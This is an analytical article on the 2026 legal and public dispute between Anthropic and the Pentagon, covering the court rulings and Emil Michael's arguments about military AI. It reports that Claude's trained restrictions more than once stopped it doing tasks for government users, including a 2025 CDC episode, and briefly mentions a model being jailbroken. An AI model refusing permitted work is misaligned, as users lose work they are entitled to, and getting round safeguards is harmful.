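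The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. In the majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the department's conclusion. He wrote that Anthropic admits it trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. He added that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

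None of these reasons depends on Anthropic being able to reach a deployed model. A model trained to refuse certain requests can refuse them on a classified network with nobody at Anthropic involved. This argument is stronger than the one Michael put first in his memo, but its factual basis is open to question. Lin examined one episode of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. On the overseas operation, she found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department he had no objection.

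Differences between the statutes probably explain part of the split. Section 3252 requires an "adversary", while section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. That wording can more easily cover a domestic company that openly builds limits into its own model. But the two courts also reached opposite constitutional conclusions about the same events. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. Katsas found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, and had given it prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

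CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticized the ruling for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of their position.

Neither case is clearly over. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on October 13, and the request was pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California, the government appealed the March injunction on April 2. The Ninth Circuit paused that appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling, and the appeal was still open in October. The Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists no separate appeal against the August judgment.

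### Removing Claude

On March 5, the department's Chief Information Officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems within 180 days, by September 1. Lin's injunction stopped the government from enforcing the section 3252 designation, but it did not prevent the Pentagon from switching suppliers. The section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout.

Meanwhile, other officials were becoming more open to working with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials, and Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was starting to use it. She noted that the government had not explained why it would work in such sensitive areas with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

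By early September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Claude, and Michael reaffirmed the blacklist that month. Reports in October said the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. Michael has ruled out Anthropic's return.

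## What did Michael say in public against Anthropic, and how well does his case hold up?

Michael attacked Anthropic in public from February 2026 into the fall, in posts on X, press interviews and podcasts. Many of the attacks were personal, but he also made a serious argument about who should set the rules for military AI. That argument is strongest as a reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company. It is weaker on missile defense and surveillance, where his own accounts undercut it.

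### The posts and the insults

Michael was still courteous on February 19, when he told reporters at a microelectronics conference that he hoped Anthropic would "cross the Rubicon" and accept that existing laws and regulations were enough, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use* (2026). He also said "We want guardrails", provided the company tuned them for military work.

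A week later, after Amodei refused the department's final terms, Michael wrote six posts on X in two hours, late on February 26 and early on February 27. The Daily Beast's *Rattled Pentagon Goon Melts Down on X After Snub by AI Company* collected them. He wrote that Amodei "is a liar and has a God-complex" and wanted to control the US military personally. He mocked Anthropic for dropping a central pledge of its safety policy that week. He told Senator Elissa Slotkin that Amodei was trying to "re-write your laws by contract" and should testify under oath. He also described Claude's "constitution" as a plan to impose corporate laws on Americans. That document sets out the values Anthropic trains into Claude, and it applies only to the model.

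Michael came closest to identifying a specific lie in a post that began "Anthropic is lying" and said the department "doesn't do mass surveillance as that is already illegal". But Amodei had argued that the government can legally buy and analyze Americans' data in bulk, so a promise to obey the law would not rule that out. He had not accused the department of breaking the law. In the same post, Michael wrote that troops should not have to call Amodei before shooting down a drone swarm, but a week later he told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had agreed to an exception for a drone swarm.

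The "God complex" charge does not fit what Amodei was saying either. When an interviewer asked him on February 27 whether Anthropic knew better than the Pentagon, he answered "We don't" and said Congress should settle the matter, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

Amodei did not answer the insults publicly. The Information reported that he "kept his cool in public" but wrote very differently to his staff. In the leaked memo, he accused the department and OpenAI of lying about their new deal. Fortune (2026) reported that he later apologized for the memo.

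Michael gave his longest early interview on March 5 to the podcast All-In, whose hosts included an old friend from Uber, for the episode *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026). One host asked him about Amodei's claim that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump. Michael called the claim "one of the dumbest things I've ever heard" and attributed it to "internal psychosis". He also asked why he would have spent three months negotiating if the outcome had been political from the start. This is a fair defense of his own motives, but it is little evidence about the motives of Trump and Hegseth, who made the decisions.

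Michael also made a more serious version of his complaint about the constitution on the same podcast. He did not want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with a model that had a "policy bias" from Anthropic's culture, though Boeing was welcome to use Claude for commercial jets. But every developer trains some values into its models. Michael half admitted this when he said he wanted two or three suppliers in case one got "wobbly", because all the suppliers except Elon Musk's company were based in San Francisco and had "that vibe".

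### Who should set the limits?

Michael argued that elected government should decide how the military uses AI. He told DefenseScoop that Congress writes the laws, the president signs them and agencies turn them into regulations, and that letting one company add its own policies "is not democratic". On the *Ruthless* podcast in August, he compared Claude to an aircraft, saying that Boeing and Lockheed do not tell the Pentagon where it can fly the planes it buys.

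CDR Salamander, who agrees with Michael, recalled having to plan in Kabul around the limits that allied governments put on their own troops. A district might have 2,500 allied soldiers of whom only 100 could fight. The example shows clearly how conditions can constrain a commander. It also shows that the US military has worked with partners who set them, although those partners were governments and not suppliers.

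Amodei replied in the CBS News interview that a private company can choose what it sells. If the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it could use another contractor, and he would have respected that. He agreed that Congress should decide in the long run, but said that Congress is slow and the law had not caught up with what AI can do. As for Boeing, he said that generals understand aircraft, which have been around for a long time, while AI is new and changing much faster. The interviewer asked how the government could ever catch up. Amodei said "there's only catching up once", because the issues were few. This answer is weak, since nobody can say when the catching up would be finished.

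Still, a company that declines to sell is not making law, because its terms bind only the customers who accept them, and the Pentagon was free to refuse. Michael's argument was unusually strong in February because the department had so little to replace Claude with on classified networks. A sole supplier's terms can work almost like a veto until the customer finds another supplier. The remedy is more suppliers, and Michael was already looking for them. *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’* (Jain, 2026) reports that by May 1 he was telling CNBC it was irresponsible to rely on a single partner.

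"The law" also covers less than Michael implied. CBS News reported on February 26 that, in the Pentagon's view, federal law already prevents mass surveillance of Americans, while internal military policies restrict fully autonomous weapons. The department can rewrite those policies without a vote in Congress, so "all lawful uses" would let it set many of its own limits on weapons.

Michael told CBS that the department had offered to acknowledge the existing laws and policies in writing. He said it would not promise a company more than that, and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". Anthropic objected that the offer was "paired with legalese" that would let the department ignore the safeguards, and Amodei gave the example "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate". Slotkin asked why Hegseth would not simply promise never to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and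 Michael told her "that's exactly what was said". Judging by his own description of the offer, the department had not made that promise.

### The problem of exceptions

Michael's practical objection to Anthropic's terms was that he could not list every exception in advance. On All-In he said he could not predict what the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. He also said the contracts he inherited had barred using Claude even to move a satellite. The objection is convincing against terms like those.

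Michael's argument is less convincing against two limits, because a contract that bans only two uses does not need to list the permitted ones. Amodei told CBS that Anthropic accepted 98 or 99 percent of what the department wanted to do, and that to his knowledge nobody in the field had run into the remaining restrictions. On Big Technology Podcast's *Pentagon Insider* (2026), Michael Horowitz, who used to work on AI policy at the Pentagon, similarly attributed the breakdown more to personalities and lost trust than to disagreement over current uses.

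But even a short ban can be unclear about what it covers, and Michael had a good example. He said on All-In that Anthropic proposed a clause against bulk collection of public information about people. He asked whether looking up one person's LinkedIn page would violate it, and Anthropic's side said yes, so they had to rewrite it. If that is accurate, the clause was hard to draft but could be fixed. The example also suggests how a cautious officer might avoid a use that Anthropic would have allowed. Amodei's evidence that nobody had run into the limits came from existing work, but Michael was trying to write a contract for uses nobody had thought of yet.

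### Missile defense and reliability

Michael's favorite example in arguing for automation was Golden Dome. The military cannot station people in orbit to aim at a missile, so requiring a human decision could let the missile through. The target is also a machine, so a mistake may do less harm than one made by a weapon aimed at people.

Amodei argued that today's AI systems are "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved. Such a weapon might shoot a civilian or fire on its own side. He also worried about accountability. If one person or a small group commanded ten million drones, there would be no soldiers in between who could refuse an order.

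The Golden Dome example does not answer this objection, because Anthropic was willing to allow missile defense. The two sides disagreed about lethal autonomous warfare more broadly. A 90-second deadline is a reason to automate the response, perhaps with purpose-built software, but it is not evidence that a general-purpose model like Claude would respond correctly.

Michael and Amodei disagreed less about the timing of fully autonomous weapons than about who should decide when the technology is ready. Amodei had not ruled out such weapons permanently. He told CBS News that Anthropic had offered to help prototype them in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, but that the department was not interested unless it could do whatever it wanted from the start. Michael said on All-In that he needed a partner to work with him on autonomy "because someday it'll be real", and that early versions were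 beginning to appear. Anthropic's terms would have given the company a say in when the technology was ready, and Michael would not accept that.

### Surveillance and purchased data

Michael insisted that the Pentagon was not the FBI, and he also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy in his interview with Pirate Wires. AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale, he said, "but I can't do that?" The question is reasonable, at least where the Pentagon wants information that any private firm could buy.

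However, AI companies mostly collect data to train models, while a government can use the same data to single people out, investigate them or detain them. According to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), data brokers sell records of people's locations, purchases and demographic details in bulk. Civil liberties groups say the government violates the Fourth Amendment when it buys such records, while the government has argued that the purchases are legal.

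The same article partly supports Michael, noting that much of the publicly reported surveillance involved intelligence agencies and Homeland Security, not the wider Pentagon. But one of the agencies it names is the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department. The FBI comparison therefore leaves out the part of his own department most relevant to surveillance.

Michael was also inconsistent about whether a limit on buying commercial data would affect the department. On All-In he complained that Anthropic did not want the department to buy "some commercial database thing that someone else could buy". He then said he was not sure the department bought such databases at all, except to recruit soldiers. According to The Decoder, Amodei wrote in his leaked memo that the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to delete a line on "analysis of bulk acquired data". That request is odd if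 the department hardly buys such data. Michael could answer that any clause may turn out broader than intended, as with the LinkedIn example, but then it would have been sensible to narrow the clause.

### Who took the dispute public?

Michael said that Anthropic leaked the talks to attract researchers and customers. When a host on All-In asked who had made the dispute public, he pointed to Anthropic's "very good sophisticated press operation". The publicity did help the company with researchers. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic by February 27.

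None of this shows who leaked. One of the earliest stories, a Reuters report in January, cited sources who described concerns that Anthropic's representatives had raised, and people on either side could have described them. Both sides were talking to the press by mid-February, and Michael argued his case on the record on February 19, a week before Amodei published his refusal.

Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the dispute had come to feel like "a show, as opposed to a contract negotiation". That seems fair to both sides. Even if Anthropic leaked, its two limits would be no less reasonable.

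### His views on AI risk

Michael thinks AI can be dangerous. On All-In he called it "as powerful as a nuclear bomb" and said a small country might use it to coerce the world. In May he described Anthropic's Mythos model as a "national security moment".

In September Michael sounded much less worried. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, had warned in a social media post, viewed more than 150 million times, that people inside the industry think AI could wipe out humanity by 2030. At a defense conference in Washington on September 10, Michael dismissed this as a "doom loop", according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026). He attributed the warning to fear of data centers and of change. He said the free market, cooperation across the industry and engagement with the government could reduce the harms. He did not answer Coxon's specific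 warning that companies were racing to build AI that improves itself.

By October, Michael had become a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, responsible for its relations with AI labs and for how they report incidents. In an interview published on October 19, he said export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line and mentioned Justice Department enforcement as another tool (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He also said, "You can't give models the control over humans." In August he had accused Anthropic of wanting to hand the system of government to a "machine god".

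Michael gave Anthropic as his example of the government acting. He said the company had refused to pull back a model after officials found that someone had jailbroken it (got around its safeguards), and that it was under export controls within two hours. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (Froman, 2026) explains that the controls, imposed in June, barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's most powerful models. Two models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for options between those two extremes.

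These views are fairly consistent about who should have authority over AI. Michael plays down its dangers when critics raise them as a reason for restraint, and stresses its power when a private company might control it, but in both cases he wants the government to have the last word. His views are less consistent with his trust in markets. In his own account of the June episode, a company would not fix a dangerous product and the government had to force it to.

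His line about models and humans also fits poorly with his interest in autonomous weapons. He could say that a commander who deploys such a weapon is still in control, but Amodei was asking whether that is true once the weapon starts choosing targets.

Michael has also changed his emphasis on Congress. In March he said of limits on military AI, "If Congress wants to act, great." In October he suggested that AI companies that call for regulation want the government to stop their rivals from getting ahead, and he proposed tools that the executive branch already has.
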